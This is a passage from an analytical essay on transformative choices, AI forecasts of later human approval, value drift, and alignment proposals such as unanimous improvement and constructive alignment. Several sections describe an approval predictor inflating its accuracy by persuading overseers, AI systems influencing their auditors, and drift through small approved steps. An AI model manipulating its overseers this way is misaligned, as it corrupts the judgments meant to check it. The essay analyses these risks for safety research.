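Here p_i is the predicted probability that person i will approve, and y_i is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the invented survey described earlier, 95 per cent of 800 type A people were glad of a life-changing decision, but only 20 per cent of 200 type B people were. A system given only the overall figure will predict an 80 per cent chance of approval for everyone and score 0.16. A system that can identify people's types from their emails will predict 95 per cent for type A and 20 per cent for type B. Sorting people into these two groups is enough to cut the score by more than half, to 0.07.

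Where there are enough past cases, researchers can also answer Villiger's question about what to do when the two kinds of evidence disagree, by checking which kind better predicted earlier parents' judgments. A proper test would seal the system's forecasts for people who were thinking about having children. Several years later, researchers would compare the accuracy of those forecasts with the accuracy of the overall approval rate and of people's own predictions.

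A good result would not refute Villiger's main conclusion that AI doesn't make a transformative choice rational. But his claim that AI cannot predict the value a transformative outcome will have for us seems too strong when many similar people have already been through the change.

AI systems already do fairly well at predicting some judgments that people make before an experience. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could achieve this without understanding individuals, by always picking the majority's favorite. If 70 per cent of people prefer one story, picking it will match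 70 per cent of them, while two people chosen at random will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The participants were judging lives they had not lived, so the model was predicting foresight approval.

### Forecasting a nation's values

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested forecasts of later values using the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) trained language models on the same survey to fill in missing answers, including answers for years when interviewers did not ask a question. Filling in a skipped year can be easier than forecasting, because the model may have data from both before and after it.

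In his largest test, Ghenis gave a version of GPT-3.5 survey results up to 2010 and asked it to predict the results for 2024. These are five of his 16 questions, with the percentage of people who gave the answer shown:

| Answer | 2010 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spends too little on education | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 |
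| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Opposed to the death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 |

The model's average error across the 16 questions was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming nothing would change after 2010. Ghenis says the model predicted the direction of change correctly for 15 questions, though his table marks two as wrong. One of these is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which didn't change. The model usually predicted too little change, as with abortion.

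A forecast that assumes no change is easy to beat, because answers to all 16 questions had changed in the past. Ghenis reports that language models also beat trend lines on historical data, but the 9.2 figure comes from the comparison with the no-change forecast.

The forecast may also cover much less than 14 years. The model's training data ran until September 2021, so it could not have included the 2024 results, but it could have included the surveys from 2012 to 2018 and much commentary on them. Ghenis acknowledges this. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that later knowledge still leaked substantially into models' predictions when the prompt explicitly set an earlier date.

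Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, several months before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 66 to 72, but the actual figure was 55. For marijuana, it predicted 73 per cent, with an interval of 70 to 76, but the actual figure was 68.5. Across the whole project, the 90 per cent intervals contained the actual figure only about 40 to 50 per cent of the time. The question about same-sex relations, which produced the largest error, is not among the 16 in the main table.

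Americans' values may not have reversed as sharply as these figures suggest. The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to a mixture of methods in 2021 and then mainly to the web, where people may answer sensitive questions more candidly. If the task was to forecast values, this could explain part of GPT-4o's error. But a system that predicts approval has to predict what people will say, so it also has to account for the survey method.

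These results are exploratory. They come from a preprint by a single researcher, who didn't register his predictions in advance and explained the reversal only after finding it. The survey also mostly interviews different people each time, so a percentage can change because older people die and younger ones replace them, without anyone changing their mind. Even perfect forecasts would show only where a country's opinions were heading, not whether a particular person would approve of a transformative choice after it had changed her.

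### Answers that change within days

To predict how people's judgments will change, researchers need to follow the same people over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this for up to two weeks, using choices about kidney transplants. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and, for each pair, chose who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order.

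Participants changed their answers to these repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and did so more often for difficult pairs. This limits the accuracy of any predictor that can't foresee each lapse or change of mood. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 80 per cent of the time, a system that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in five.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models on the answers and compared the most and least stable participants. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group with a neural network trained separately for each person, and 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Some of this gap is expected, since people who keep changing their answers are harder to predict. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session also made more errors on later questions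 the further they were from that session, which bears more directly on changing values. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

Some of the steadier participants relied on fewer of the eight features as the study went on. If they were tired, an AI system should follow their earlier choices. If they had worked out what mattered to them, it should probably follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Making choices about imaginary kidney patients for two weeks probably didn't transform anyone, yet it was already hard to tell a change of mind from tiredness. It is likely to be even harder to tell what lies behind a convert's new judgments.

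### Questions with an answer to wait for

AI systems have become much better at forecasting events. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. On September 5, an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winning system's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

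The recent tournaments in which AI systems succeeded were not a strict contest between AI and the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies likens those successes to exhibition results. But the article also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a separate benchmark, so the improvement is hard to dismiss.

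Tournament questions avoid contamination because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions. A question about approval could work the same way, such as whether Hugh, the overseer who might take a job abroad, will say on October 1, 2031, that he approves of having taken it. If he takes the job, his answer will settle the question as clearly as the market price settles a question about oil. Unlike the price of oil, though, the result depends on who is chosen as the judge. Hugh's answer depends on standards he may not have formed yet, and a "yes" won't show whether the job met his old standards or replaced them.

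The system also has to predict what Hugh would say both if he took the job and if he turned it down. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why this is harder than an ordinary forecast. Suppose someone asks whether the American economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The best forecast may be yes, even if a Democratic victory does no harm, because a bad economy could lead voters to choose them. Similarly, Hugh may be likely to approve if he takes the job, but only because he wouldn't take it unless he already loved living abroad. To choose on his behalf, the system needs to know what difference the job itself would make.

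About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, but nobody can do this with Hugh's life. Winning the Metaculus Cup is also weak evidence that a system can forecast someone's judgment decades later, because the competition lasts only about four months.

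### Forecasts that change their subject

A forecast about a person's values can influence those values. Villiger discusses Sharadin's 2023 point that an algorithm can predict preferences more accurately by changing them to fit its predictions. Suppose Netflix recommends a kind of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. It could correct its prediction, or it could keep recommending similar films until she comes to like them. The second approach can work because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure.

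An approval predictor could look better than it is if it influences the people whose approval it predicts. Suppose 60 per cent of overseers would approve of some outcome if the system left them alone, and the system predicts that all of them will approve. It will be right 60 per cent of the time. If it also sends them persuasive explanations and 90 per cent end up approving, the same prediction will be right 90 per cent of the time, but only because the system changed the overseers' views. This could happen without any planning by the system, since training that rewards accuracy may favor whatever increases it, including persuasion.

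Forecasts can also influence a choice before a person makes it. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each considering an important decision, such as whether to study law or medicine. Some imagined their futures with guidance. The others talked to one or more AI avatars that had the participant's face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of the participant's voice. Each avatar represented the participant after taking a particular option.

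Participants who met an avatar for only one option were significantly more likely to move towards that option than those who relied on guided imagination. When participants met avatars for both options, some moved in each direction. For another group, the system added a third option it devised from each person's goals and values, and these participants were substantially more likely to choose a new option than the imagination group. The five groups averaged only about 38 people, but the result suggests that an AI system can add an option someone hadn't considered and make it attractive.

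Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the avatars simulations, not prophecies, and did not test their accuracy. Participants rated an avatar's account of its achievements and its satisfaction with its life as the most valuable part. The system built each avatar partly from what the participant currently hoped to have and believe 30 years later, so what sounds like hindsight approval may come partly from present hopes. If law would make someone care less about the things she now hopes for, her avatar might not reflect that change, and she could mistake her present hopes for her later judgment.

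Conversation alone can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them and received cash incentives. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

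These changes may not have affected anyone's basic values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. The advantage disappeared against coached debaters when the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length. Some participants may only have learned something relevant, though information can also mislead. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes, whereas an AI assistant might talk to an overseer every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could also influence the people who audit them.

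Researchers could measure this influence by randomly choosing which overseers saw the system's forecast and arguments, then comparing the two groups' later judgments. If 78 per cent of those who saw the forecast and arguments approved, compared with 65 per cent of the others, the system would have raised approval by about 13 points. This would work for a change that only some people went through, as long as the groups didn't talk to each other. It wouldn't work if a system changed everyone's world, because the system would influence both groups.

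### When everyone changes at once

Suppose an AI system could run the economy so well that nobody had to work for a living, and its designers wanted it to do so only if people would approve 30 years later. A prospective parent can consult millions of parents, but nobody has lived in such an economy. In Villiger's terms, the system therefore couldn't use other people's values about the outcome and would have to generalize from people's values about other things.

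Even after 30 years, there would be no unchanged group for comparison. In Paul and Healy's imaginary trial, the students not bitten by a vampire showed how the bitten ones would probably have answered otherwise. If everyone stopped needing to work and 90 per cent later approved, nobody could tell how much of that approval came from better lives and how much from new standards. Opinions would also have changed over 30 years for other reasons. American support for legal marijuana, for example, rose by 20 points between 2010 and 2024 without any change as large as the end of the need to work.

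Asking more people wouldn't make up for having only one case. Parents have different children and different lives, so their individual surprises partly cancel out in a large group. People in a transformed society would share its schools, its media and perhaps the same AI system, so they might all approve or regret the change together. Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence by calculating an effective sample size:

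$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of people asked, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from differences between societies rather than between people in the same society. Before the first transformation, there is nobody to ask. After it, if ρ is just 0.05, asking a million people in the transformed society gives us about as much information on how such transformations usually go as asking one person in each of 20 transformed societies.

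The best reply is that an unprecedented outcome usually has parts that have happened before. Retired people, heirs and lottery winners already live without needing to work. So do some people who have lost their jobs but receive benefits, though they are much less happy. Industrialization, mass literacy and contraception have already changed whole societies. An AI system could study these cases and combine what it learned, much as Kind's skilled imaginer builds a new experience out of familiar ones.

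This reply works best for warning about outcomes people would disapprove of. If a proposed economy would leave most people isolated, and people have hated isolation almost everywhere, a forecaster has good reason to expect disapproval without understanding the rest of the proposal. Predicting approval of the whole is harder because the parts can affect one another. Retired people, for example, can enjoy their free time partly because they had careers first, and lottery winners live among people who still run the shops and hospitals. An outcome with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, many of which may never have occurred together.

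Precedents can also mislead if nobody knows why they turned out as they did. In the 2024 survey, Ghenis found that 67 per cent of the richest quarter of Americans fully accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 per cent of the poorest quarter. He suggests that rich people's values could be a guide to everyone's values under abundance, though he grants that income may not cause the difference. If income does cause it, giving everyone the income of today's richest quarter might raise acceptance from 55 to about 67 per cent. But if education or city life explains the gap, extra money might change little. And if the cause is being richer than other people, abundance can't extend the effect to everyone.

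Earlier transformations of whole societies could provide a test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an ideal experiment on long-term forecasting that would start with an AI system that knew nothing about modern events. Researchers could give such a system only what people knew in 1900 and ask it to predict what people would think about contraception in 1970. They would need to keep out all later knowledge, and they would have no opinion polls from the early part of that period. Passing would show only that the system could predict the effects of changes that people made and argued over for decades.

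How far the reply applies therefore depends on the outcome being forecast. If 20 countries had used an AI school system for a generation, their experience would be a reasonable guide to what would happen in another country. If no country had used one, forecasters could still learn something from human teachers, textbooks and educational television. But all the evidence about how pupils later judged their education would come from people who had learned what to value mainly from other people.

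## Acting when no forecast of later values can be trusted

A woman who can neither imagine what parenthood would be like nor find enough parents who were once like her still has to decide whether to have a child. Putting off the decision for long enough amounts to deciding against it. Since she can't rely on a forecast of what she will later think, she needs a reason to choose that doesn't depend on such a forecast.

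### Choosing in order to find out

The woman can't know how much she would value being a parent, but she may know whether she wants to discover who she would become. Paul suggests that she decide on that basis instead. If she wants to find out, she can rationally have a child for the sake of that discovery, which Paul calls "revelation", and if she would rather not, she can rationally stay childless. Either way she acts on a preference she already has, so her choice can be authentic as well as rational.

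*Choosing to be changed*, an essay on this proposal, applies it to Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't tell what the work would be like or how it would change her values. On Paul's account, she can rationally go if she values new experiences and wants to discover how this one would change her. The essay objects that this reason overlooks who Julia already is, what she is committed to, and moral considerations such as how her choice affects other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about someone who has a child to find out who she will become, because her reason shows no concern for the child.

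Paul might reply that this is a moral objection that would apply equally to someone who had a child purely for her own happiness. That seems fair. Paul also accepts that people can have other good reasons for a transformative choice, as a queen might if her country needed an heir. But discovery is then only one of several reasons, and the woman still has to decide how much it matters. *Choosing to be changed* argues that it should often matter very little.

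Valuing discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. A man torn between adopting a child and entering a monastery would find out who he becomes either way. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that Paul's proposal gives no way to value one discovery above another. Someone with a strong taste for discovery would even have a reason to try heroin, and Paul would need other considerations to explain why they shouldn't.

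### Aspiring and committing

Callard's alternative is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that she doesn't yet hold. Someone who takes up wine tasting can't yet appreciate what experts find in a good wine, but she suspects there is something to appreciate and wants to become a person who can. Callard calls her reasons for starting "proleptic". They are provisional, because she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of the good she is aiming at. She can act rationally from the start and correct her idea of the goal as she learns. Callard thinks many parents go through something similar, spending so long thinking and learning about parenthood that the decision is only one step in a longer change.

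Aspiration suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. A man deaf from birth can learn a lot about cochlear implants, but he can't start learning to hear until he gets one. Aspiration also helps only people who already feel drawn to the new value. The contented woman in Paul's talk doesn't aspire to be a parent, so she has no proleptic reason to become one. And a partial grasp of a value can be badly wrong, as when a recruit joins a cult in search of wisdom that its leader doesn't have.

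Chang's proposal doesn't require even a partial grasp of one's later values. She distinguishes transformation by an event, such as years of looking after a child, from transformation by the choice itself. A person whose other reasons leave a choice open can commit to one option by an act of will, and so become someone who has most reason to take it. Chang holds that the will strengthens an existing reason, whereas Christine Korsgaard holds that it can create one from nothing.

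Many philosophers doubt that people can give themselves reasons in this way, because it is then hard to see how a wholehearted decision could be mistaken. Chang limits this problem by letting commitment settle only choices that other reasons leave open. But when a choice is transformative, it is hard to tell whether other reasons do leave it open. If the woman doesn't know what parenthood would be worth to her, she may not know whether her reasons are evenly balanced or one option is far better for her.

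### Choosing as the person one already is

*Choosing to be changed* recommends that people also consult their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that they endorse on reflection. Julia values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go to Syria whatever the work turns out to be like. Similarly, a man whose friend's mother has died gives up watching a football match to keep his friend company. He does this because comforting a friend is part of friendship, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

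This kind of reason can hold even after a person's values change. If Julia comes home hating medicine, she can still explain why it made sense to go. She can also explain it to her patients and her family, who might not be satisfied to hear that she went because she was curious about who she would become.

Deciding by practical identity counts only the earlier self's values. A man who thinks of himself as someone who puts friends before family would always have a reason not to adopt. This is the chauvinism about one's current values that worried Pettigrew. Identities can also conflict. If Julia's father is seriously ill, she may have to leave to be a good doctor but stay to be a good daughter. The method works best when a commitment clearly applies and the chooser has no wish to outgrow it. It works less well for someone who is considering a new life because she has begun to doubt her present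 one.

### Keeping a way back

Ullmann-Margalit thinks people facing a big decision can't calculate the best option, but can still act reasonably by making the break with their past life smaller and easier to undo. For example, a couple considering marriage might live together first.

The Stanford entry extends this advice to prison, which can change a person as much as marriage does. It suggests that prison life should differ less from life outside and that prisoners should have a real chance of parole. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues similarly that a judge who imposes life without parole excludes all later evidence of how the prisoner has changed.

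A person who follows this advice doesn't need a forecast at the start, because she can collect evidence as she goes. But some changes, such as having a child, can't be made in small steps. A month of fostering can teach someone about broken nights without teaching her what it is like to be responsible for a person for life. A trial may also go well only because it is a trial. A couple, for example, may get on better while each of them is free to leave.

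Small steps also make it easier to drift into a major commitment. A couple who move in together, then share a bank account, then buy a house may end up married in all but name without ever asking whether they wanted to be.

### The risk of changing as a reason in itself

A person who can't predict how her values will change may still know that she would be putting them at risk. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this risk can be part of what makes an experience good or bad. Mountaineers don't want to break a limb, but most would value a climb differently if it had no dangers. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues and no longer caring about her pupils. If she manages to help them despite that risk, she can take a pride in her work that she couldn't have without it. Other risks, such as the danger to a child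 that every parent has to accept, only make an experience worse.

A chooser can know now that her values might change, and she can weigh that risk in her decision. A socialist might turn down a job at a bank because he doesn't want to risk losing his convictions, even if he thinks he would probably keep them. Someone else might take the job partly to find out whether her convictions are strong enough to survive it. Thinking about the risk can also help after the choice is made. For example, a teacher who knows that she might become jaded can watch for the signs.

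Randell argues that decision theorists miss this value because of how they usually measure utilities. The method, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised, starts with a best outcome and a worst one. Give these utilities of 10 and 0. To measure an outcome in between, a person finds the gamble between best and worst that she considers exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. If it is a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome, the utility of the outcome in between is

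$$(0.75 \times 10) + (0.25 \times 0) = 7.5$$

With this method, a climber must therefore judge how much it would be worth to reach the summit for certain. Randell objects that a climb with a certain result is no longer the climb that the climber values. Pettigrew's solution has the same problem, because he uses this method to measure the utilities in his weighted sum over selves.

One reply is to describe the outcome more fully, as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell thinks that this builds the risk into the outcome and still treats success as guaranteed. But a climber who is safely home can value having reached the summit more because she might have failed. A past risk can be part of a certain outcome, so the measurement problem looks less serious than Randell suggests. Her more basic point still holds, because a person can reasonably care about putting her values at risk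 whether or not they end up changing.

### Choosing for someone else

Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere with other people's "autonomous self-making". He thinks interfering with someone's personal choices is even harder to defend when she chooses a transformative experience to discover who she will become. The duty would count strongly against a husband hiding Julia's letter of acceptance because he was sure that Syria would change her for the worse. It is less clear what the duty requires when her choice would also transform others, such as young children she would leave behind.

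Parents choosing for a baby can't defer to the baby's own choice. Deaf children who receive cochlear implants ideally get them very young, usually before age three. If parents wait until the child can decide, they deprive the child of much of the benefit of an early implant. Each choice also leads to a community with goods the other lacks, and disability advocates such as Elizabeth Barnes argue that being deaf is different from being hearing but not worse.

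The son's later judgment may not settle the matter either. The two possible lives are so different that an adult who has lived one can't easily say what the other would have been worth to him. The Stanford entry compares this to Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose parents choosing between two embryos pick the one with a genetic defect that will cause monthly migraines. The person who grows from it can't easily claim that they harmed her, because otherwise she would never have existed. Similarly, if an implant would make the boy a radically different person, he may have no complaint whichever way his parents decide.

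But most people would think that the parents in the embryo case did something wrong. This suggests that a choice can be bad even if nobody will be in a position to complain, so the deaf boy's parents can't justify their decision just by showing that he won't object. They have to defend it with reasons they have now, such as what each life would offer him. They can also keep part of the other life open, for instance by making sure he learns sign language even if he gets an implant.

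### When one decision transforms everybody

A government or company that deploys a powerful AI system might change everyone's values at once, which would make most of the advice for individuals harder to follow. Julia can go to Syria for the sake of discovery because she is the one who will change. An official may be curious about what people would become if nobody had to work, but has no similar right to find out, since many of those people may not want to know.

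Akhlaghi's duty supports the same conclusion, because the official would be taking over other people's self-making. But schools and universities already shape people who didn't choose to be shaped. The philosopher Jennifer Morton describes how students with no interest in protecting the elite can enter an elite university and leave as part of that elite, with a stake in keeping things as they are. They then influence the policies that shape the next generation. No one could obey a ban on all such influence, so people need to decide how much of it to accept and on what terms.

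A society also has no single practical identity that could guide the official. Its members include believers and atheists, people who love their work and people who hate it, so the official needs reasons that people with very different commitments could accept. A vote would help, but it would record only foresight approval, and children and future generations couldn't take part.

Keeping a way back is also harder for a whole society than for one person. A person who regrets a new life can ask for help from people who stayed behind. But if nobody had worked for 30 years, few people might still know how to run the old economy, and perhaps few would want it back.

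### Acting only when every set of values agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require a system to know which values a person will end up with. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the inaction policy:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

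Here V_θ(π) is, as before, the expected total reward of π when every step is scored with θ. If several policies pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on, where improving means doing at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one. This objective was called unanimous improvement in the earlier comparison of eight objectives.

The rule also avoids having to put two selves' values on one scale, because each self compares the policy with inaction using only its own scores. If we doubled all of a later self's rewards, or added 3 to each, both sides of that self's comparison would change together and the verdict would stay the same.

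But in Bob's case only inaction passes. Suppose the system acts for H steps and shows him conspiracy theories at k of them. With the rewards given earlier, the totals for natural Bob and influenced Bob are

$$V_{\text{natural}} = 10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

$$V_{\text{influenced}} = -100(H-k) + 100k = -100H + 200k$$

Over H steps, inaction scores 10H by natural Bob's values and −100H by influenced Bob's. Each showing raises influenced Bob's total by 200 but lowers natural Bob's by 110, so natural Bob's values rule out any number of showings k above zero. Over three steps, for example, a single showing would reduce natural Bob's total from 30 to −80.

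The rule allows an option only if every self rates it at least as highly as inaction. Inaction itself therefore always passes, and no self can veto it, however much that self dislikes it. Influenced Bob rates three steps of inaction at −300 but still can't rule them out. Diana has the same rewards as Bob, so the rule never allows her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise.

The rule permits actions that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. If Bob's kitchen were on fire, for example, both of his possible selves would presumably want the system to warn him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no such actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

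They also think their model could apply to a society, with each reward function standing for the combined preferences that its members might come to have. A single possible future society that would rather have been left alone could then veto a change that all the others would welcome. The system also needs a list of every set of values that could arise. If the designers miss some way the change might affect people, as they may well do when the outcome is transformative, the resulting values won't be on the list and can't block the change.

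### Asking a mentor

A system could also hand unfamiliar decisions to someone it trusts. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among the world models it considers plausible. This pessimism discourages it from trying anything unprecedented, so it can defer to a mentor, such as a human, and learn from what the mentor does.

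Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents whose mistakes may be impossible to repair. Most learning methods come with guarantees that assume an agent can recover from any mistake, and they work by trying more or less everything. In this model, μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, and the agent's overall chance over T steps is the product

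$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

where s_t is the situation and a_t the action. Small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any method either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give a method for cases where the mentor follows a policy of a kind that an agent could learn when mistakes are recoverable. With this method, how often the agent asks and how far its record falls short of the mentor's both approach zero as the period grows longer.

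Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain when such an agent should ask its mentor for help. The agent acts for itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in all others. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Because one catastrophe is final, the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor over the whole period has to shrink towards zero as the designers plan for longer periods, not just grow more slowly.

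These guarantees assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, that she simply reports what she would do when the agent asks, and that her answers follow a pattern the agent can learn. The mentor is also the standard for the agent's performance, so an agent that matches a reckless mentor has met its target. Finally, the guarantees assume that what counts as a catastrophe stays the same even when the mentor's values change.

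An experienced doctor teaching an agent to prescribe common drugs might come close to meeting these conditions. An overseer asked whether to end the need for work probably wouldn't, because she may have no settled answer to report. Even the participants in the kidney study sometimes changed their answers to repeated questions, and those questions were much easier to understand. Suppose the overseer would say yes on 60 per cent of days and no on the rest. An agent that asks once may treat that day's answer as her policy. Asking 100 times would show that she is divided, but not what the agent should do.

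Asking her can still help when her answers are inconsistent. The inconsistency shows that she hasn't made up her mind, which is a good reason to wait or to give her more information. She may also be quite sure about some parts of the question, such as that nobody should lose their home. But until she decides, she can't tell the agent what her decision would be.

The agent faces another problem once its actions have changed the person it acts for. If it judges whether a situation is familiar only by outward facts, it may treat a question as settled because she answered it ten years ago, and so act on values she no longer holds. If it asks her again, she may approve because of how its earlier actions changed her.

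### Ten small steps

Suppose an AI system makes only small, reversible changes, and the overseer has to approve each one. We can test this policy with a simple model in which positions on a line stand for possible ways of running a society. The overseer's values start at 0, and she accepts any move to a position at most 1 away from her current values. The system proposes a move to 1, which she accepts. Living with the change moves her values to 1, so she accepts a move to 2, and so on. After ten moves, society is at 10. She approved every step, but she would have refused a move straight to 10 at the start.

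She needn't adapt completely for this to happen. Let a be the share of the distance that her values move towards each new arrangement. If the system always proposes the furthest move she will accept, society's position after n moves is

$$x_n = 1 + a(n-1)$$

| How far her values follow each change (a) | Position after ten moves |
|---|---|
| All the way (1) | 10 |
| Half the way (0.5) | 5.5 |
| A quarter of the way (0.25) | 3.25 |
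| Not at all (0) | 1 |

So the drift depends on how readily people get used to things, and making each step smaller would only slow it down. It also doesn't help much that each step is reversible. At 10 she would accept a move back to 9, and in principle ten such moves would return society to 0. But somebody would have to propose them, and she would refuse a proposal to go straight back to 0, because 0 is too far from 10.

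The drift can be good. Many people in 1800 would have refused a society in which women vote and hold office, but most of their descendants are glad to have one. In the model, moral progress and slow corruption look the same, because each is a series of acceptable steps that leads somewhere unacceptable to the person who took the first one.

Suppose the designers also check each proposal against the overseer's original values, and never let the system go further than 3 from where she started. Society then stops at 3, even if 10 would be much better and everyone living at 3 can see that, so preventing drift in this way causes lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give a more personal example, in which engineers train a therapy chatbot on the initial values of a man called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the outset, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, although he would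 otherwise have come to question them.

The overseers could let themselves reset the starting point, but this brings the drift back. If they reset it each time they reach the limit, they will get to 10 after three resets, at 3, 6 and 9.

A compromise would be to use the original values to trigger a review. When society had moved a distance of 3 from its starting point, the system would have to stop, show the present overseers what the first ones wanted and why, and wait until they deliberately decided to continue. This would catch changes that happened because nobody was paying attention. It would do less about changes that the overseers had come to believe in, since they might no longer find the old reasons convincing.

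### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. People have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and form them partly by using tools and dealing with other people. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how a system influences this process. The system would still try to improve people's well-being, but only in ways that met five constraints:

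- It should not create too much conflict between a person's layers of preference.
- The person should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

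Several of these make up for each other's weaknesses. The requirement that she endorse the result is a form of hindsight approval, so by itself it would let a system convert Bob to conspiracy theories as long as he approved afterwards. The limit on influence might prevent the conversion, and the constraint on factual error would prevent it if the theories were false. The factual constraint also lets designers treat Bob and Diana differently, which they couldn't do using rewards alone. It wouldn't help with purely moral disagreements, such as whether the Russian nobleman should give away his land, because Kanwal and Tran restrict it to matters of fact.

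The limit on influence bears most directly on drift. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π_0 the baseline policy. The gap between them is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where d measures the distance between the preferences we would expect under each policy. Kanwal and Tran require Δ(t) never to exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the gaps never to exceed a budget B.

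They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula makes it a limit on the total distance from the baseline. If the overseer would have stayed at 0 without the system, her ten small steps produce gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Setting δ to 1 would block the second step, so this constraint does stop the drift.

A lasting change keeps using up the budget even after the person has stopped changing. The ten gaps add up to 55, and so do the gaps of someone who moves to 1 and stays there for 55 steps. Over a long relationship, a fixed budget therefore leaves room only for tiny or temporary changes. The formula can also miss large changes. If a system is equally likely to push someone to +10 or to −10, her expected position is still 0, so the gap is zero.

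Measuring from a baseline carries less risk of lock-in than measuring from a person's original values, because a baseline allows for changes that would have happened without the system. If the overseer would have reached 5 on her own, the system can stay near 5. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to include some intervention. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing its pupils with a human tutor's. But someone has to choose the baseline, and once a system has changed everybody, nobody can observe how their values would otherwise have developed.

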